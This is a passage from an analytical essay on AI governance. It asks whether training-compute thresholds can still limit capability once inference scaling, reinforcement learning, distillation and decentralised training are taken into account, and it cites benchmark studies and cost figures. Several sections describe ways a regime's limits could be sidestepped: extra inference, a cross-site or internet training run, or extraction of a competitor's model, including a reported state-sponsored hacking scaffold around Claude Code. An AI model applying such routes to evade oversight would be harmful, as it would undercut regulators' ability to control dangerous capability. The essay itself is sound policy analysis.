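Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference. This cautious judgment doesn't address whether a model could help cause another kind of catastrophe, such as a biological attack. It is also more than a year old. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by the half-year of their release and finds that newer ones generally score higher with the same number of tokens and can usually use more tokens before their scores stop rising.

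Someone who favours controlling training can accept these findings and still think the condition holds. Ruiloba Portilla, who did the work on a MIRI fellowship, also finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any given inference budget, and that the gains from extra inference eventually level off. If so, running a weak model for longer cannot make it arbitrarily strong. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, and open-weight models trail them. Dangerous abilities would therefore probably appear first in large data centres that the draft already monitors, and a freeze on training would keep open-weight models from catching up. Ord adds that when a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, its weights are worth less to anyone who wants to use it at scale.

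Controlling large training runs may not be enough, because dozens of models had already passed the draft's training limit by 2025. Training compute limits a model's abilities, but that offers no protection against models that have already had plenty of it. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, science and programming, so a plateau in those scores doesn't show that a model's most dangerous abilities have levelled off at a safe point. Ord's argument about cost is also little reassurance if someone needs good results on only a few harmful tasks.

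AI research is an even harder case for the condition. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies said AI was already writing a substantial fraction of their code, and its role has grown since. They also cited independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. But the condition doesn't require full automation, only a model that can do a substantial part of the work. A developer could run such a model in a monitored data centre without any training run for inspectors to detect. The draft forbids the research itself, but to enforce that ban, inspectors would have to understand what the model was being used for.

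Which of the two readings is right depends partly on where a dangerous model is. If it exists only on its developer's servers, a regime could regulate inference at the large data centres it already monitors and protect the weights from theft. If the weights are public, a later ban on training can't undo the release, and the regime would have to cover any cluster able to run the model for the harmful task, perhaps including those below 16 H100-equivalents.

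By late 2026, it is therefore risky for a regime to assume that no dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues set their training limit low because nobody can reliably say at what point a model becomes dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to models already in use, and a judgement from August 2025 can't resolve it.

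## How far can more inference make up for less training?

A limit on training compute holds capability down only if models below the limit can't catch up by running for longer. This became a practical question when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on several mathematics and science tests, reasoning before answering raised a model's score by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

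### How extra inference helps

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. A model that can write thousands of tokens before answering can split the problem into steps, notice mistakes and change its approach, instead of having to get everything right in one pass. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling.

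In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same task many times, and a majority vote, a second model or an automatic test selects an answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 500 give 99%. If the model can't do the task at all, *p* is zero and no number of attempts helps. The selection method must also be able to pick out the right answer. On a coding task, a majority vote won't find a solution that turns up once in 100 attempts, but a test that runs the code will.

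Search combines the two methods. The model writes several partial solutions, scores them and extends only the most promising. The gains can be very large in games, where the rules determine who has won. Ord reports that the Go program AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without it, the program's rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

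An agent's actions bring in information from outside the model, such as error messages or test results, which the model uses to choose its next step. When the record of earlier steps becomes too long, the scaffolding can replace it with a summary, so a run can continue for many millions of tokens.

Early language models gained little from most of these methods. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the models' answers were too weak for extra attempts to be worth the compute, and the models struggled with long inputs. Better base models and reinforcement learning changed this, so how much inference a model can use well depends on how developers trained it.

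### Ord's thousandfold jump

Ord first argued in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that inference scaling could undermine training-compute thresholds. In an example from the version revised that October, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁷. The first model is below the EU's and California's thresholds, and the second is above both.

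The example depends on an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Ord cites earlier research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training. Another of Ord's essays, *How well does RL scale*, cites two estimates near the middle of that range, both of which equate 1,000 times more inference with 100 times more training. The table applies these rates to a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and shows the training compute of the model it would match if given more inference.

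| Extra inference | If 10× inference is worth 10× training | If 1,000× inference is worth 100× training | If 10× inference is worth about 3× training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 10,000× | 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Ord's figure of 10²⁷ is in the middle of the range. The larger uncertainty is whether any of these rates holds across four orders of magnitude. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach plateaus that no amount of extra compute can get past, and that raising a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise puts the useful span of the trade-off at "often a few orders of magnitude", so a 10,000-fold increase would be at or beyond the end of it.

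Ord replies that developers keep extending the range, and points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model can improve over a range that wide. Ord also expects the first large increases to be for a few important tasks, where someone might use 100,000 times the usual amount of compute.

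### The 2023 estimates

One of Ord's sources is a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. They examined five techniques: changing a model's size relative to its training data, removing weights, tree search, repeated sampling, and chain-of-thought reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one, and in some cases up to two. For example, a model with a tenth of the training compute of AlphaCode, a programming model, could match it by using about 30 times more inference compute for repeated sampling.

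Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combined techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because many of them work in the same way. They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failures do no harm, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. For those tasks, a million times more inference could replace a thousand times more training. That is the same jump in training compute as in Ord's example, but it takes a hundred times as much inference. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, though they mentioned hacking and chip design as possibilities.

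These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They predate reasoning models, and Villalobos and Atkinson could not measure a trade-off for chain-of-thought reasoning because models then either used it or didn't.

### What public benchmark runs show

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 study of reasoning models combines benchmark scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four main tests cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields and reasoning over long documents. For each range of token use, the study averages the ten best scores and tracks how that average changes as token use rises.

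The study used this method to find both the plateaus, which appear in every half-year of releases, and the lead of models with more training compute. Some of the levelling off would occur anyway, since no score can exceed 100%. The curves also compare different models rather than one model at increasing token budgets, so a weak model that writes at great length and still fails would make extra tokens look less useful than they are to a better model.

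The study's exchange rate comes from a single comparison. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test. Models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the numbers quoted don't support this:

- 1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4
- log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.16

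A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be 25-fold, or 2.8 million tokens. Both figures fit the 2023 range of one to two orders, so the error doesn't overturn the study's conclusion. The precision is limited anyway, because each band of training compute is half an order of magnitude wide. Models from the two bands could therefore differ in training compute by about 3 to 30 times. Most training figures for closed models are also estimates.

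A cleaner comparison uses OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day. The larger one took nine times more training compute. It scores higher on every benchmark, but it doesn't always gain more from extra reasoning. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gains 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gains more. Each of these rates is based on only two points, the low and high reasoning settings, so the 5.15 figure could change a good deal with more data.

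Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model generally had its advantage on the harder benchmarks. These results suggest the opposite of the study's conclusion that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard tasks. If a small model gains less from each extra token as tasks become harder, extra inference is a worse substitute for training on those tasks.

The study also includes few agentic tasks and doesn't consider repeated sampling. The lack of repeated sampling is a serious gap for a regime, because someone trying to get the most from a small model would probably sample many answers and keep the best. There isn't enough data to show whether the exchange rate between training and inference compute is changing over time.

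### From tokens to operations

Exchange rates measured in tokens exaggerate how much more inference compute a model with less training needs. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. Under the rule of 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of active parameters, 14.4 times as many tokens take 14.4 times the compute only if both models have the same *N*.

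| How the two models differ | Active parameters of the less-trained model, relative to the other | Extra operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 100% | 14× |
| As in the gpt-oss pair (3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters) | 71% | 10× |
| Size and data by the same factor | 32% | 4.6× |
| Size only | 10% | 1.4× |

The real penalty could therefore range from almost nothing to slightly more than one order of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that makes the best use of a given training budget. If models now differ more in data than in size, the upper rows of the table are more realistic.

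Long reasoning also reduces the saving, because attention uses more compute per token as the text grows. A small model can mostly avoid this by making many short attempts instead of one very long chain of reasoning.

Ord makes a similar adjustment in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A developer who replaces a tenfold increase in pre-training with extra inference pays about ten times more for every use. This is consistent with needing 1,000 times more inference to replace 100 times more training, or about 32 times more for each tenfold step. If a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, it costs 3.2 times more per token, so using the smaller model with extra inference costs 32 ÷ 3.2, or ten, times more per use.

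Extra inference quickly becomes unaffordable for a company with millions of customers, but it may be very cheap for someone with a few valuable tasks. If the earlier model with 30 billion active parameters uses 10,000 times more compute on a million-token task, the total is 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 4,500 of its training run. Training a model with a thousand times more compute would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations. When extra inference works, it therefore takes far less compute than a larger training run for anyone with only a few tasks.

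### Agents with millions of tokens

The best evidence on how individual models respond to larger budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The models could submit answers repeatedly in both, but they received feedback on whether an answer was correct in one condition and only confirmation that it had been saved in the other.

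The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that evaluators typically use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets rose far more than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
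| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the TerminalBench rate is extrapolated from a small increase. Still, both contrast sharply with HealthBench, where a budget 625 times larger barely changed how well the models handled medical conversations.

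McFadyen and colleagues also used results from the institute's earlier cybersecurity tests, in which ten models tried 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Five models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one.

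Newer models could also solve tasks that older ones could not solve at any budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two attempts. Reach increased with each generation on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, while the tokens needed per solved task fell on only four. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also states that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of inference.

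These findings support the view that training sets a limit, but they don't show that training compute alone sets it. McFadyen and colleagues compare models by release date, and a newer model may owe its advantage to better methods as well as more training compute. Better methods can also make an old result much cheaper to reproduce. Epoch AI reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell less, by roughly threefold, because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2.

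### One long run or several short ones?

The same number of tokens can achieve more or less depending on how they are divided among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long. With ten attempts, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only three to six percentage points on the other three benchmarks.

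Repeated sampling helps users only if they can pick out a good answer from the samples, which is easy for code that comes with tests and hard in medicine. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a language model can do much of this selection on some benchmarks. If that works more widely, repeated sampling will also help with tasks that have no automatic check.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent gains more from continuing a session than from starting again. They gave four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes or speeding up code. Each session could use up to 100 million tokens. Because the problems are scored on different scales, Liu and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings by comparing the best solutions found at different token budgets.

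Independent attempts give a baseline that we can calculate exactly. Suppose one side makes *n* attempts at a problem, the other makes *m*, and the side with the best attempt wins. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*). On the Elo scale, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*n* ÷ *m*), or 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. An agent that learns from its earlier work should improve faster than this.

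Several agents did so at first. They continued to improve up to 100 million tokens, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase on the combined results. At that stage, starting afresh would have used the tokens better. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons. The three sessions also beat ten shorter ones by 355 points. On a programming contest problem, the best human contestants did not slow down as the agents did. They kept improving for days and eventually overtook the agents.

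A rising Elo rating doesn't mean that a weak model is catching up with a strong one. The best of ten poor solutions beats a single poor solution ten times in eleven, even if all of them are useless. The token counts also include text that an agent rereads at each step. The system stores and reuses most of the work of processing that text, so multiplying 100 million tokens by 2*N* would overstate the compute.

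*Infrathon* (2026), a November benchmark for improving the software that runs AI systems, gives a more favourable picture of long runs. It compares one long run with two or four shorter ones that use the same total GPU time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. It won on all six tasks with the model Astra, but on only three of the six with Claude. How well an agent uses a long run evidently depends on the model and the task, so a plateau measured on one agent may not hold for another.

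Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, built with the evaluation organisation METR, tests what programming tasks a model can complete with a very large budget. The model must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. An attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

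The current leaderboard allows up to ten billion tokens per attempt, the same number that a 10,000-fold increase would give a million-token task. Even so, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but they also rebuilt several that had passed a check for memorisation.

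### Gains that don't come from the base model

Inference is only one way to get more from a finished model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls improvements that don't depend on a better base model "non-model gains". It distinguishes inference gains from systems gains, which come from tools, scaffolding and narrow fine-tuning, and from asset gains, which come from restricted resources such as classified data.

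Goemans and colleagues' most relevant example for training thresholds is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them. By the 6*ND* rule, a model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach even the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Such a small increase suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2, the leading open-weight model, was already close to Gemini 3.

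Systems gains can spread more easily than models, because anyone can copy a good scaffold once it is published. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a debugger and a code browser, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a hacking campaign. Asset gains are harder to measure, but Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training would have. Few people have access to restricted data, so asset gains matter mostly for governments.

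Goemans and colleagues largely accept the objection that the base model still limits what all these additions can achieve, since most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best model. They want rules on models to continue alongside rules on companies, agents and cloud services.

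This reply is persuasive for harms that need only a fixed level of skill. A model skilled enough to find a certain kind of vulnerability can do harm even if a frontier model could find ten times as many. A training threshold keeps the models below it less capable than those above it, but it doesn't cap their skill at any particular level.

### What a training threshold still limits

At the rates in Ord's example, using 100 times more inference compute gives a model the performance of one with 10 to 100 times its training compute. A regulator worried about what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can do in ordinary use should therefore also look at models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers only the top of that range, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ covers none of it. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research agent, built on o3, may already have outperformed a model pre-trained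 with 10²⁶ operations while staying below California's threshold.

The margin a regulator needs depends on the task:

- **Advice and judgement.** HealthBench scores barely rose with longer runs, and repeated sampling helps only if someone can recognise the best answer. A training threshold is a fairly good limit here.
- **Work that a computer can check.** This includes much programming, some mathematics and the search for software vulnerabilities. Models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking exercises, and a thousandfold shortfall in training may be possible to make up. The threshold is weakest here.
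- **Very long or difficult projects.** Large budgets help strong models, while weaker ones level off early. Training still sets the limit, but better post-training can raise it.

Biological weapons don't fit clearly into one of these groups. Extra inference can improve a model's reasoning about a published method, but a computer can't easily test whether a pathogen would work. Repeated sampling should therefore help less than it does in hacking, where an attacker can try an exploit on a copy of the target. None of these benchmarks measures that difference directly.

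Post-training is a particular problem for thresholds because it can teach a model to use far more inference while adding little to its total training compute. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for such models, so that the rules would apply to any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to models above about 10²⁴ whose developers had post-trained them to use inference heavily. This would cover many of the models most likely to be more capable than their training compute suggests, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count, and the rules would lose the single clear number that makes thresholds attractive.

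## Can a regime still tell training from inference?

A regime that limits training but permits inference needs a way to tell them apart. This was simple when nearly all training consisted of predicting human-written text. Models now also learn from text that models write, including their own attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers use models to write synthetic data for pre-training, and they train smaller models to imitate larger ones (distillation). In all these cases, a model first runs as in any other inference, and developers then use its output to update its weights or another model's.

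### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a cycle with five steps, which developers repeat hundreds or thousands of times:

1. A controller picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems. This takes almost no compute.
2. The model writes several attempts at each task. This is inference, and it uses the same software that serves finished models to customers.
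3. A program or another model scores the attempts. If a model does the scoring, this is inference too.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This is training in the narrow sense.
5. The system copies the new weights to the chips that write attempts.

In a common version of step 4, the software takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for that task and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each right attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When the model solves a task 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of 16.

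Most of each cycle usually goes to writing attempts. The share was 49% in Gholipour and colleagues' own tests, or 58% when the model reasoned at length, and they cite other measurements of about 70% to over 90%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on training models for Cantonese, it was 81% (373 of 462 seconds) for a model with eight billion parameters and 87% for a larger one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports about five times as much GPU use for inference as for training during reinforcement learning.

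Writing the attempt accounts for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. It takes 20% of the operations, or 2*N* of the 10*N* per token that reinforcement learning takes by the count given earlier. Writing takes so long because memory bandwidth is its main constraint, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes.

Writing's share of operations rises if developers discard attempts that would teach the model little. If they keep one in ten, the model writes ten tokens for every token it learns from, and writing takes 20*N* operations out of 28*N*, or 71%. A reinforcement-learning run is therefore mostly inference by chip time, but mostly training by operations unless developers discard many attempts. Legal thresholds are set in operations, whereas an inspector in a data centre would see how the chips spend their time.

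### Learning from another model's output

Synthetic data further separates training from inference, because one model can generate the text and another can train on it. Microsoft, for example, trained phi-4 on synthetic data generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In an essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimate that generating this data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, which they call a relatively extreme case.

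In distillation, a smaller model can learn from the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

A company can also learn from a competitor's model by asking it questions. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 15 trillion in the earlier example. Anthropic's chips did the same work for these exchanges as for any other customer's. The exchanges would barely show up in a count of operations, although the answers drew on everything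 Anthropic had spent on training Claude.

### AlphaGo Zero's ladder

A developer can also repeat the process with a single model. Extra inference lets the model give better answers than it otherwise could, which researchers call amplification. The developer then uses distillation to train the model to give those better answers without the extra inference, and starts the next round with the improved model. Ord illustrates this method, called iterated distillation and amplification, with AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind started with random weights and no human games.

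Given a board position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, both using a search that called the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. Over 40 days the program played 29 million games, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 rounds.

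AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Its final Elo rating with search was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best humans. The network had started from random play, so its rating of 3,055 without search came entirely from distilling what the search had found. But distillation did not make search unnecessary, because the other 2,130 points required extra inference in every game.

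Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab had yet been seen to do this successfully with language models, although reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on output from o1. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla judged that the preconditions were in place. Models were getting smaller, and the cost of running one standard set of tests was falling by a median factor of 73 a year, so good training examples were getting much cheaper to produce. Outsiders still could not see whether developers were running the full loop.

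Published models already use a mild form of amplification followed by distillation, writing 16 attempts and learning from the best. When the Allen Institute extended Olmo's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. The scores had not fully levelled off when the developers ran short of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that different training methods have different ceilings, so more rounds alone may not be enough.

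These gains are modest next to AlphaGo Zero's. Go's rules settle who won each game, while many language tasks have no comparable way to judge success. Ord thinks the loop might therefore work in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere. If it works, a company could make its best model much stronger before releasing it. Ord worries that governments might not notice, since the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a model goes on the European market.

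### What a limit on single runs leaves out

Even a perfect count of the compute used in one training run covers only part of what a developer does with its chips. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
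|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

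The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. If OpenAI's other work performed half as many operations per dollar, its final runs would account for 9.6% of spending but about 17.5% of operations, which is still a minority.

MiniMax spent about $109 million outside its final runs. At the price Heim and Koessler used, that would pay for roughly 150 runs of 10²⁴ operations, each a tenth of the EU's threshold. A rule that applied that threshold to each run separately would cover none of them.

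Small experiments don't produce the most capable models, which is one defence of such a rule, but they show developers which methods work. A competitor who learns of those methods can reach the same result for much less. A regime meant to slow progress therefore has to cover experiments too, which is why the MIRI draft restricts some research as well as large runs.

### Training across distant sites

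The case for controlling training also relies on large runs needing thousands of chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways this could change. One company could link several of its own data centres, or many participants could pool their hardware over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches the first kind, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a suitable method. Groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and send parts of it to a central program, which merges what arrives without waiting for groups that are slow or have failed. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally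 trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, splitting the chips into eight groups kept 80% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 40% for a single group. Each site in a run like the one Epoch AI sketches would still be large and easy to find, but inspectors would have to add up the computation done across a company's sites.

Training over the internet is harder to oversee and much smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest such pre-training runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models such as Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

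Two newer runs don't close the gap. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its run as the largest of this kind so far. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, trained in 40 days, mainly on consumer graphics cards. The table compares both runs with an earlier one, using the 6*ND* rule to estimate training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
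|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least eight B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. That is impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but far from the current frontier. Another developer, Macrocosmos, has since announced a distributed training run for a 100-billion-parameter model.

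Epoch AI doubts that such projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, but it thinks the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. A network that matched the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is twice the EU's threshold.

Lower limits would already affect all three runs in the table. Each exceeds the 10²² operations at which the MIRI draft would require approval, and Covenant-72B used almost half the amount the draft would ban. Each Covenant participant's eight B200s equal about 18 H100s in processing performance, which is over the draft's limit of 16 for unmonitored hardware. Most of the Pluralis participants would have been far below that limit. The draft would still count their run as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find hundreds of small machines.

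### Why attempts travel better than updates

Pre-training over slow connections is difficult because each update the machines exchange is about as large as the model. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging one update to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. With the usual method, the whole run would take 5,000 years.

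Lidin and colleagues reduced the traffic by having each participant train alone for 30 steps and then send a compressed update. Compression shrank each update more than 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about two. Such methods make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group of chips to eight did as much harm as losing a third of the training compute, and Avraham and colleagues' run was 63% as efficient as a conventional one on H100s.

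Attempts in reinforcement learning are much smaller. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, and the machines that write attempts don't need to exchange anything with each other. They need new weights, which take up about 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters, but they can keep writing while these arrive because they can use weights that are two to five updates old. If the weights are too old, the attempts no longer reflect what the current model would do, and the updates become less reliable. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule for how many machines a run needs, given their speed, the time an update takes, the delay in sending weights and how old the weights may be.

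INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run by the company Prime Intellect, used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Hardware that is too slow or too scattered for pre-training can therefore supply much of the compute for this later stage of training. Developers often separate writing attempts from updating weights even within a single facility. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with 16 chips for writing and eight for updating.

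### Which inference should count?

A natural rule is to count any inference whose output changes the weights as training. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning clearly qualify. The EU also counts the compute used for privately generated synthetic data, but the revoked US order did not, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates. Counts generally omit the compute for reward models, the separate models that score attempts.

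The earlier example, a model with 30 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, can show the effect of these choices. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 20% to its pre-training compute, synthetic data adds 25%, and the model also learned from a teacher model that took ten times as much compute to train.

| What the rule counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
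| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| These and the synthetic data | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| These and the teacher's training | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

Counting all the inference in the developer's own process raises the total by less than half, which matters only for models near a threshold. Counting the teacher's training compute, which the EU does not do, would multiply the total by eight and take the model past the EU's limit. This is defensible because much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. But one teacher can have hundreds of students, and the rule would treat even the weakest as a frontier model.

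A plain sum also counts every operation equally. Epoch AI estimates that going from GPT-4o to o1 took less than 10% extra compute, yet the score on a graduate-level science test rose from 48% to 77%, helped by longer reasoning at run time. The same compute spent on pre-training would have changed very little.

Experts can disagree even about a well-documented run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, while Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so the share measured in operations should be smaller than the share measured in chip-hours. Counting hours instead of operations therefore doesn't explain why the paper's estimate is lower.

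### What an observer can detect

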